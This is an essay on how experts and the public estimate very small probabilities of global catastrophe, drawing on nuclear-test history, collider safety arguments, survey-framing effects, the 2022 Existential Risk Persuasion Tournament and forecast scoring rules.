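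These rates are a rough guide at best. Most of the errors in the journals came from rounding and transcription, and many of them don't change a paper's conclusion. Physicists who write a safety report for a famous machine also get far more scrutiny than the average medical researcher. But to bring P(not A) down to one in a billion, they would have to be about a million times more reliable than researchers for whom 1 in 1,000 papers deserves retraction.

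### Two cases from nuclear weapons

During the Second World War, according to Nautilus, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the American bomb project, that a fission bomb might be hot enough to start fusion in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air, and that the reaction might spread around the planet.

Emil Konopinski and two colleagues summarised the relevant calculations in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided. This protects the conclusion against bad data, but not against a process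 nobody thought to include. They seem to have recognised the difference, since they ended by calling for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

The probability usually attached to this episode came from Compton, who told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discusses the risk as three in a million, about nine times higher, and finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. He notes that Konopinski and his colleagues gave no probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. The physicists do not seem to have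 been very worried. Hans Bethe told Scientific American that it never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, and *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Enrico Fermi jokingly taking bets on the end of the world hours before the test.

Weapons designers seriously underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test the United States conducted at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

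Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo as their main example of a faulty model. They say, as many histories do, that the designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, and that this reaction supplied most of the energy. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. It was believable because lithium-7 was poorly understood at the time. Estimates of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Bates, Chadwick and their Los Alamos colleagues simulated the test with modern computer codes, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield, and scientists at the rival Livermore laboratory got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect other errors, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under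 extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

Castle Bravo remains a good example of experts failing at a task they knew had high stakes. It is also a warning about explaining failures afterwards, since the lithium story lasted for decades and reached the standard histories. But the designers misjudged the size of an explosion by a factor of about two, which is little evidence of how often physicists wrongly rule out the end of the world.

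### The collider safety reports

The most detailed attempts to rule out a catastrophe concern particle colliders, which critics feared could cause three kinds of disaster. A collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light. It might create a *strangelet*, a clump of hypothetical "strange" matter that converts ordinary matter on contact. Or it might make a small black hole that grows until it swallows the Earth.

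The usual reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York used this argument to put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of containing one. They say that this 0.3% chance would easily overshadow the estimated risk. But most errors would leave the Earth safe, so their claim is true only if the chance of disaster, given an error, is above about 1 in 1.5 million.

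According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Kent found conceptual errors in both of the main RHIC papers. The figures in one showed only that the Earth was unlikely to be destroyed very early in a run. The reasoning in the other would have allowed people to call the machine safe even if it was likely to destroy the Earth after five years. Ord and colleagues concede that some of these may have been typesetting errors.

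They also count as a flaw the anthropic problem that Tegmark and Bostrom raised in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Only survivors can look back on a safe record, and after correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion a year. But the problem was not a flaw if Thomas is right that no such correction is needed.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would have to be to be acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and the Earth has 6.5 billion people, the second term of the formula has to stay below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without a substantial argument, and wanted more work on the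 question before the collider ran.

The physicists who defended the LHC did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. That may be accurate if his argument is sound, but nobody can be that sure that an argument is sound. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is little evidence for so low a probability, because fifteen safe years would be 98.5% likely even if the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year.

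### The risk if the argument fails

The formula needs a value for P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. Choosing 50%, on the grounds that the argument has failed and we no longer know anything, is just equal weighting again, this time over "disaster" and "no disaster". With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, it would make the LHC's risk 1 in 20,000, equivalent to 325,000 expected deaths.

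A better approach is to ask what we would believe if nobody had made the safety argument. For a black hole to swallow the Earth, the LHC must be able to make one, it must fail to evaporate, and it must grow quickly. The prediction that the LHC could make black holes comes from speculative theories, so if physicists are badly wrong about those, it will most likely make none. If we give the three conditions chances of 1%, 1% and 10%, each taking the earlier ones as given, the risk without the safety argument is 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented, but people can argue about each of them. Multiplying that risk by a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed gives a floor of one in a billion for the estimated risk.

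Alexander makes a similar point in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, which is the confidence *inside* the argument. The confidence *outside* it, which is what a person should believe, must be lower because a programmer may have introduced a bug or somebody may have swapped the candidates' names. In his view, a flaw takes us back towards our prior. For example, if we were at 50% and a deranged man told us that an angel had promised the incumbent the same chance of winning as the model gave, we would stay at about 50%.

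He applies this to people who used the cosmic-ray argument to put the LHC's risk at figures such as 1 in 10²⁵. A person who is 99% sure that the argument is sound can use it to lower their estimate by a factor of at most 100:

P(X) ≥ P(not A) × P(X | not A) = 0.01 × prior

If their prior was one in a million, they can lower it to one in 100 million but no further. The caution was justified here because the simple version of the argument had a gap. Black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, whereas slower ones made in a collider might stay inside it.

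The same limit applies to the claim that the probability of extinction must be tiny because extinction is one future among endless possibilities. Someone who is 90% sure that this reasoning is sound can use it to lower their estimate at most tenfold. If their estimate would otherwise be 10%, it must be at least 1%. They may still believe that extinction is extremely unlikely, but they need another reason to believe it.

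Lotteries are an exception. If Bob holds one of a billion tickets, his chance is one in a billion, and allowing for errors doesn't raise it. The draw may be fixed, but we have no more reason to think it is fixed for Bob than for anyone else. Extinction differs from Bob's ticket because it covers many possible outcomes, and we know of no mechanism that gives every outcome the same chance.

### Objections to the correction

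In *AGB's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, AGB objects to general advice against extreme probabilities. AGB asks whether, if people normally expressed probabilities in millionths, the same adviser would still become nervous at 99%, or only at 999,999 millionths. AGB adds that conjunctions force us to be extremely confident about something. For example, if every lottery ticket had to have at least a one in a million chance of winning, the probabilities for a billion tickets would add up to at least 1,000.

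This rules out any fixed minimum for probabilities. The formula doesn't impose one, because the lower limit it gives depends on the particular argument and on what we would believe without that argument. Someone who assigns a probability of one in a trillion to an elaborate story about the future may simply be multiplying the probabilities of its many uncertain details.

Another worry is that the correction would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the correction to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should accept the one in a billion at face value, the estimate is

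0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the calculated figure.

### Lowering the floor

Although any argument may be flawed, a second one can still help if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC combines arguments like this. They argue that several different physical theories imply that small black holes evaporate almost at once. If those theories are wrong, the black holes should still carry an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they carry no charge, cosmic rays should also have made them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed these stars long before the stars reached their observed ages.

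Suppose each of the three arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But the same two physicists wrote all three, and a mistake about gravity could affect more than one. If the second and third each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail rises to 1 in 10,000. Independent replication helps because separate teams are less likely to make the same mistake. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" of experts who try to show that the danger is real.

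Evidence from nature is especially useful because it can take the place of a theory. A physicist who doesn't know what happens in a high-energy collision can still observe that stars have survived trillions of them. But this evidence is weaker if the natural collisions differ from the experimental ones in ways that affect the danger, which is why the speed of the black holes mattered so much.

### Near-certain predictions of doom

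The formula also pulls down probabilities close to 1. Suppose a person accepts an argument that makes doom 99% likely if it is sound, gives it an 80% chance of being sound, and would put doom at 10% without it. Their estimate should be

0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 81%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* (2026). He thinks their parables show that an AI catastrophe is possible but not that it is nearly certain. Even a 90% chance of failure at each of five stages gives only a 59% chance that all five fail, and he puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%.

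A reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, accuses him of the multiple-stage fallacy and urges him to question his optimism as well. The formula supports that request. If there is a 10% chance that his five stages are the wrong way to look at the problem, and doom would then be 30% likely, his 2.6% becomes 5.3%. He recognises the asymmetry himself. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 1% comes to think this figure has only a 90% chance of being correct, with a 2% chance that the risk is 30% and an 8% chance that there is no risk. Their estimate should rise to 1.5%.

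*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that general uncertainty should cap anyone's estimate of doom at about 80%. It argues that, for someone starting near zero, 90% is not much harder to reach than 10%. This is right as a claim about the strength of evidence. Going from one in a million to 10% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 110,000, while going from 10% to 90% takes evidence that multiplies them by only 81. But if a single argument is all that moves someone from near zero, they can't reach 90% unless they are at least 90% sure that the argument is sound.

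The post uses Covid-19 as its example. People who said in February 2020 that there was about a 90% chance of disaster were right, even though they got many details wrong. They could check their reasoning against an epidemic that was already spreading.

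## How question format changes people's estimates of extinction

Most published probabilities of extinction are judgements people gave in answer to a question, and the wording of the question strongly affects the answer. People tend to spread probability too evenly over the options they are shown, even if they have never heard of the principle of indifference, and this distorts small probabilities far more than large ones.

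### Spelling out the parts

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler described one such effect in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A calls up a certain amount of support, s(A), from whatever memories and reasons come to mind. If B is the alternative, then

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

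Listing the parts of an event separately usually raises people's estimates of its probability, because it reminds them of cases they would otherwise have overlooked. In one experiment, students gave an average estimate of 58% for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three average estimates added up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when the question divided them into accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes.

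The same thing can happen with extinction. Suppose that "humanity dies out" has a support of 1 for some listener and "humanity survives" has 19, which gives extinction a probability of 5%. If somebody then divides extinction into AI, war, pandemics and other causes, and the supports of the four parts add up to 3, the judged probability rises to 3/22, or about 14%. If somebody instead describes survival in detail, and its support triples to 57, the probability of extinction falls to 1/58, or under 2%. These numbers are invented, but Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects. A speaker can therefore raise or lower an audience's estimate without offering any evidence, by listing more ways humanity could die out or more ways it could survive.

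Sometimes people should change their estimates after seeing a list of dangers, because it includes one they had forgotten. The theory predicts the direction of the change but not which estimate is closer to the truth. Asking some people about extinction and others about survival, without listing how either could happen, won't reveal the problem, because the probabilities people give to two alternatives tend to add up to 100%. The inconsistency appears only when somebody asks about the specific ways an outcome could happen.

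*Support Theory* also reports that the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies, such as how many deaths per hundred have a given cause. This is less useful for estimating extinction than it is for insurers, since there is no population of civilisations to imagine counting.

### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that when people divide 100% among the items on a list, their answers lean towards an equal share for each item, a bias they call *partition dependence*. They suggest that people start by giving each of n items a probability of 1/n and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias appeared across five studies, both for separate events and for numerical ranges. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading specialists in decision analysis showed it too.

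A simple formula shows why this matters so much for rare events. Let w be the weight that a person leaves on the equal share:

answer = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × belief

Here are the answers if w is only 10%, a figure chosen for illustration:

| What the person believes | List of two outcomes | List of ten | List of a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 28% | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.01% | 1.01% | 0.11% |
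| 1 in a million | 5.00% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

Someone who believes 30% gives nearly the same answer whichever list they see. In the two lower rows, the list almost entirely determines the answer, so we could hardly tell from the answers that one person thinks extinction is a hundred times more likely than the other does. The objection to forecasts of extinction is the extreme case in which w is 100% and belief has no effect on the answer.

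Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found the same pull in prediction markets, even though traders had money at stake. In these markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so prices can serve as probabilities. The researchers ran a two-hour laboratory market and a field experiment that lasted several weeks, with contracts on basketball and World Cup football. Traders faced the same uncertain results, divided up in different ways. Prices moved towards 1/n, so a range of results cost more in total when the market sold it in separate pieces. Data from existing markets in economic statistics and horse races fitted the same pattern. Another theory might explain any one of these four results, but Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no other theory explains them all.

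Asking people to name the outcome they expect, without numbers, creates a different problem. In *Prediction That Conflicts With Judgment*, Sun and LeBoeuf (2025) find that people don't always predict the outcome they consider most likely, because they also consider its absolute probability. The astronomer who gave 0.40 to the deadly outcome on the starship list, and about 0.006 to each of the others, might well decline to predict disaster.

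### The 2022 tournament

The most ambitious attempt to ask these questions carefully is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It is the source of the 0.38% that The Irish Times quotes for extinction caused by AI. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom worked on a particular danger such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, published a long interview with the institute's research director, who describes four stages:

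1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anybody else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to change its own.

All participants answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of 45 questions about nearer events. They also had to explain their answers, and wrote more than five million words. The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on the questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Paying for accuracy was impractical for the 2100 questions, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

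A catastrophe, in the tournament's sense, kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The totals in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the figures for particular causes are those of experts on that cause:

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
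| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same |

The two groups agree on natural causes, which have geological and astronomical records, but differ by a factor of about eight on AI and nuclear war. Karger had wondered whether experts exaggerate every small risk, but the bottom row is evidence against that.

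Support theory might lead us to expect estimates for separate causes to add up to more than the estimate for the total. Yet the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and natural causes add up to less than 0.5%, while their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. Causes nobody listed may explain part of the gap, but medians also don't have to add up. If three people each see a 3% chance of extinction, and each attributes all of it to a different cause, the median for every cause is zero while the median total is 3%.

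People who gave a high figure for one danger tended to give high figures for the others. Karger suggests that they may think the world is generally fragile, expect AI to increase the other dangers, or just be pessimists. How people use the response scale could also contribute. If one person writes 1% to mean "very unlikely" and another writes 0.01% to mean the same thing, the first will seem more worried about AI, bombs and viruses alike.

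The experts were not a random sample. The organisers wrote to researchers and spread the word through their own contacts, and about 500 people applied. Of the experts who took part, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection may also have worked in other directions. Karger recalls that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought there was nothing to worry about, and he suggests that the most worried experts may have felt too busy to spend months on forecasts. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

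### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped discussion would bring the two groups into agreement, but it mostly didn't. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger puts little weight on even this change, because news about AI arrived during the tournament and members of a team don't make independent forecasts.

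Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought. The temptation to do this is greater for distant dates, when nobody will be embarrassed by being wrong. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried the others were.

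The first of those findings has an innocent explanation. A curve that will rise steeply in thirty years may look nearly flat today, so a worrier and a sceptic can expect the same things over the next two years. The overestimate of other people's worry is harder to explain this way, but it could just come from spending time with people who agree with you.

A smaller project tested whether more time would reduce the disagreement. The institute brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for about 50 to 100 hours each. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. By the end, according to Karger, they understood each other's arguments well but had hardly changed their minds. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer, and expected the best of these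 to narrow the 25-point gap by about one point.

The organisers then asked about the next thousand years, and widened the outcome to include disasters in which AI halves the population and leaves people much worse off. The concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%, whereas their estimates for 2100 had differed 250-fold. Both groups also gave a chance of roughly 90% that AI will surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. So a good part of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous was about when disaster might happen, and about how bad an outcome has to be before it counts.

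### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

The institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates who belonged to neither group. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, with 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked the same pool of people a different form of the question. They first showed respondents ten probabilities of known events, including the chance that a fair coin lands tails (1 in 2), that lightning kills a person over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and that a newborn becomes president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million.

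The estimate fell from 5 percent, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. A government that multiplied each figure by eight billion lives would get 400 million expected deaths from the first and about 530 from the second.

The researchers had changed two things at once. The new question used odds instead of percentages, and it came with examples of rare events. Laid out as a table, half of the experiment is missing:

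| | No examples of rare events | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 5% | not asked |
| Odds (1 in X) | not asked | 1 in 15 million |

Either change could account for most of the effect. A percentage question suggests numbers from 1 to 99, and going lower means counting decimal places, whereas with odds a respondent just adds zeros. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement remarks that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low while a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high. People also tend to see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections.

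The examples might change people's estimates by teaching them what small numbers mean. Someone who wrote 2% for "hardly ever", for instance, would learn that being killed by lightning is thousands of times less likely than that. Or the examples might act as anchors, pulling answers towards the figures they contain whether or not those figures are relevant. Answers of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are close to the figure in the example about the president, which may be a sign of anchoring.

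A later test gives some support to anchoring. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the examples, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", and if so, we shouldn't treat their answers as numerical estimates. But the test doesn't show how the other respondents arrived at their answers, or how asking for odds without giving examples would have affected the estimates.

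The missing half of the table would be easy to fill in. Commenters on the announcement proposed giving one group percentages with rare examples, such as lightning at about 0.0003%, and another group odds with common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. One commenter expected the examples to matter more than the format and offered a small bet, but another thought odds would produce very low answers even with hardly any examples.

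Both groups in the tournament put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, on the one question where they could use physical evidence. If that is anywhere near right, the lower figure, 1 in 15 million for all causes together, is hundreds of times too low. The lower figure is therefore not a reliable correction, and the 5% may be much too high as well. The survey mainly shows that most of these respondents had no particular number in mind before they were asked.

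### Whether experts do the same

If the response format affects the experts' 6% just as much, many arguments about extinction depend on that choice of format. Nobody has published a test of this in which experts and superforecasters answer the second form of the question. Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried it.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on the experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters use probabilities all the time. A critic accepted this but replied that an effect much smaller than a factor of nearly a million could still be large. If the change of format lowered the superforecasters' figure a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold, they would put extinction at about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 170,000 respectively,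 and the experts would be the less worried group.

The percentage scale did not stop the tournament's participants from giving very small numbers. They gave 0.004% for extinction from natural causes, and the superforecasters gave 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction caused by AI by 2030. This gives some reassurance that the scale did not force their higher estimates for AI by 2100.

The superforecasters' answers were also fairly stable across questions. In another set of questions, their median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225% instead of 0.38%, and it rose to 1% assuming that human-level or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070. These figures don't fit together perfectly. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, and if it has at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, a 1% risk in that case implies at least 0.5% overall. But the definitions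 of advanced AI differed, and the discrepancy is about a factor of two, far smaller than a factor of 750,000.

The background material on AI that the organisers gave to participants may have anchored the experts' estimates. It listed seven earlier estimates of the danger, four of which were 5%, and the experts began at 6%. The numbers could also be close because the earlier estimates and the experts' own both reflect the opinions of the same fairly small community. The superforecasters had the same material and ended up more than ten times lower, so it can't have anchored everyone near 5%.

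Long experience with a risk doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of small probabilities. In Scotland, professional avalanche forecasters tend to overestimate the chance of triggering an avalanche, as do the people who use their forecasts. Both groups also underestimate how steeply the risk rises from one level of the official danger scale to the next.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an end-of-scale effect, in which people overestimate low probabilities on average because an estimate near zero has far more room to be too high than too low. Taking the median limits the influence of a few extreme answers, but it won't correct a tendency that most of the group share.

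On the other hand, people often treat a very unlikely event as impossible until a researcher asks about it, and then give it too much weight. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans after the tournament, calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the idea in physics that measuring something can disturb it. Surveys can therefore only record people's estimates after the question has inflated them.

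### Asking about rare events

For known risks, a researcher can at least check which form of question gets the most accurate estimates. Karger demonstrated this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking her the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, reasoning that people rarely die of lightning nowadays and that allergies to stings are fairly common. Karger said the actual figure is around 1 in 50,000.

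She went well past the figure he had given her, so she wasn't simply anchoring on it. The example helped because she knew something about how stings compare with lightning. It's much less obvious how to compare lightning with a hostile superintelligence, and a person with nothing to go on may just copy the example. Comparisons probably help more when people have relevant knowledge that they find hard to turn into a number.

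Karger also gives an example of an estimate that should have come with a comparison. By his account, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction, and gave about 15% as her optimistic estimate.

He hopes to work up to questions about extinction by starting with easier ones. Researchers know roughly how many people lightning will kill this year. They know less about how many it will kill fifty years from now, since technology and habits change, but they still have a base rate. If a question format produces better answers at each step, that is a reason to try it on questions with no base rate, although that last step is by far the largest.

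Readers of the institute's plans suggested other methods. A researcher could first ask for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then for a figure. This would spread the scale evenly over small and large probabilities. But respondents may then drift towards the middle of the range of magnitudes they are offered, as Fox and Clemen's work would predict. The researcher could also repeat people's answers back to them in another form. Someone who gives engineered and natural pandemics together a 1% chance of ending humanity, and natural ones 0.8%, may be surprised to hear that they have attributed four-fifths of the risk to natural pandemics.

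Little evidence has come out yet on which ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events. In 2024 Karger described a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers, but they came from only a few hundred people and he wasn't sure they would hold up. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

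### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The first feedback comes from the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by the middle of 2025.

Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more badly. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils:

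| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone is weak evidence. The four results together are stronger evidence. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. If the four questions were independent, this would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. They aren't independent, because one unexpectedly fast trend in AI could produce all four surprises, so the true factor is much smaller.

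The experts' advantage didn't extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field.

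Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat two crude rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that current trends will continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule will look accurate until the year of a catastrophe, so its success on these questions is little reason to use it for extinction.

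The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust. The correlations between the two were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about the year 2100. With 38 questions, the comparison could easily have missed a modest relationship. But worriers and sceptics had also given surprisingly similar answers about the near future, so even many more such questions would do little to show which group was more accurate. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and the two groups do differ on some of those. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%.

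## Scoring, combining and using forecasts of rare catastrophes

To say that one forecaster was more accurate than another, somebody needs a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades a probability once people know the result. The two most common rules are penalties, so lower is better. Let f be the probability someone gave to an event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *Brier score*, named after a meteorologist, is

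(f − o)²

The *logarithmic score* is −ln f if the event happened and −ln(1 − f) if it didn't.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, call a rule *proper* if people expect the smallest penalty when they report what they really believe. Both of these rules are proper, but a simpler penalty, the distance between f and o, is not. Someone who believes a disaster has a 10% chance would expect a penalty of 0.18 if they said 10%, but only 0.10 if they said zero, so the rule would reward them for understating the risk.

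If the true chance of an event is p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Nobody can avoid the first part on the right, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second part is the excess penalty for being wrong about p. For the logarithmic score, the excess is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The two rules treat rare events very differently. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000:

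| Forecast | Excess Brier penalty | Excess log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (ten times too high) | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1 in a million (a thousand times too low) | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |

Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, and one forecaster says 1% while another says one in a million. On average, the Brier rule penalises the first error about 80 times as heavily as the second, because it squares the error in percentage points, which is 0.9 for the first forecast and 0.1 for the second. The logarithmic rule also takes account of ratios, so it penalises the two errors about equally, which is why Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic rule for existential risks. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule, whereas the maximum Brier penalty is finite and can be offset by good forecasts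 on other questions.

They also describe a dispute about whether to penalise underestimates of catastrophic risk more than overestimates, since underestimates do more harm. They oppose this because a lopsided rule would reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk, and policymakers can allow for the difference in harm themselves once they have an honest forecast.

### A thousand questions

A good rule doesn't help much without enough results. Suppose three people each answer 1,000 unrelated questions about disasters that each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000. The first always says 1%, the second always says 1 in 1,000, and the third always says one in a million. Here are their total log penalties:

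| Disasters that happen | Chance of this | Says 1% | Says 1 in 1,000 | Says 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| One | 37% | 14.6 | 7.9 | 13.8 |
| Two | 18% | 19.2 | 14.8 | 27.6 |

More than a third of the time, no disaster happens and the person who was a thousand times too low gets the best score. That person also beats the one who says 1% unless there are at least two disasters. The Brier rule separates the person with the right probability from the one who was a thousand times too low even less, with an expected lead of 0.001 over all 1,000 questions. On a single ordinary question, such as who wins an election, a 70% forecast scores either 0.09 or 0.49, so luck on that one question would far outweigh the lead.

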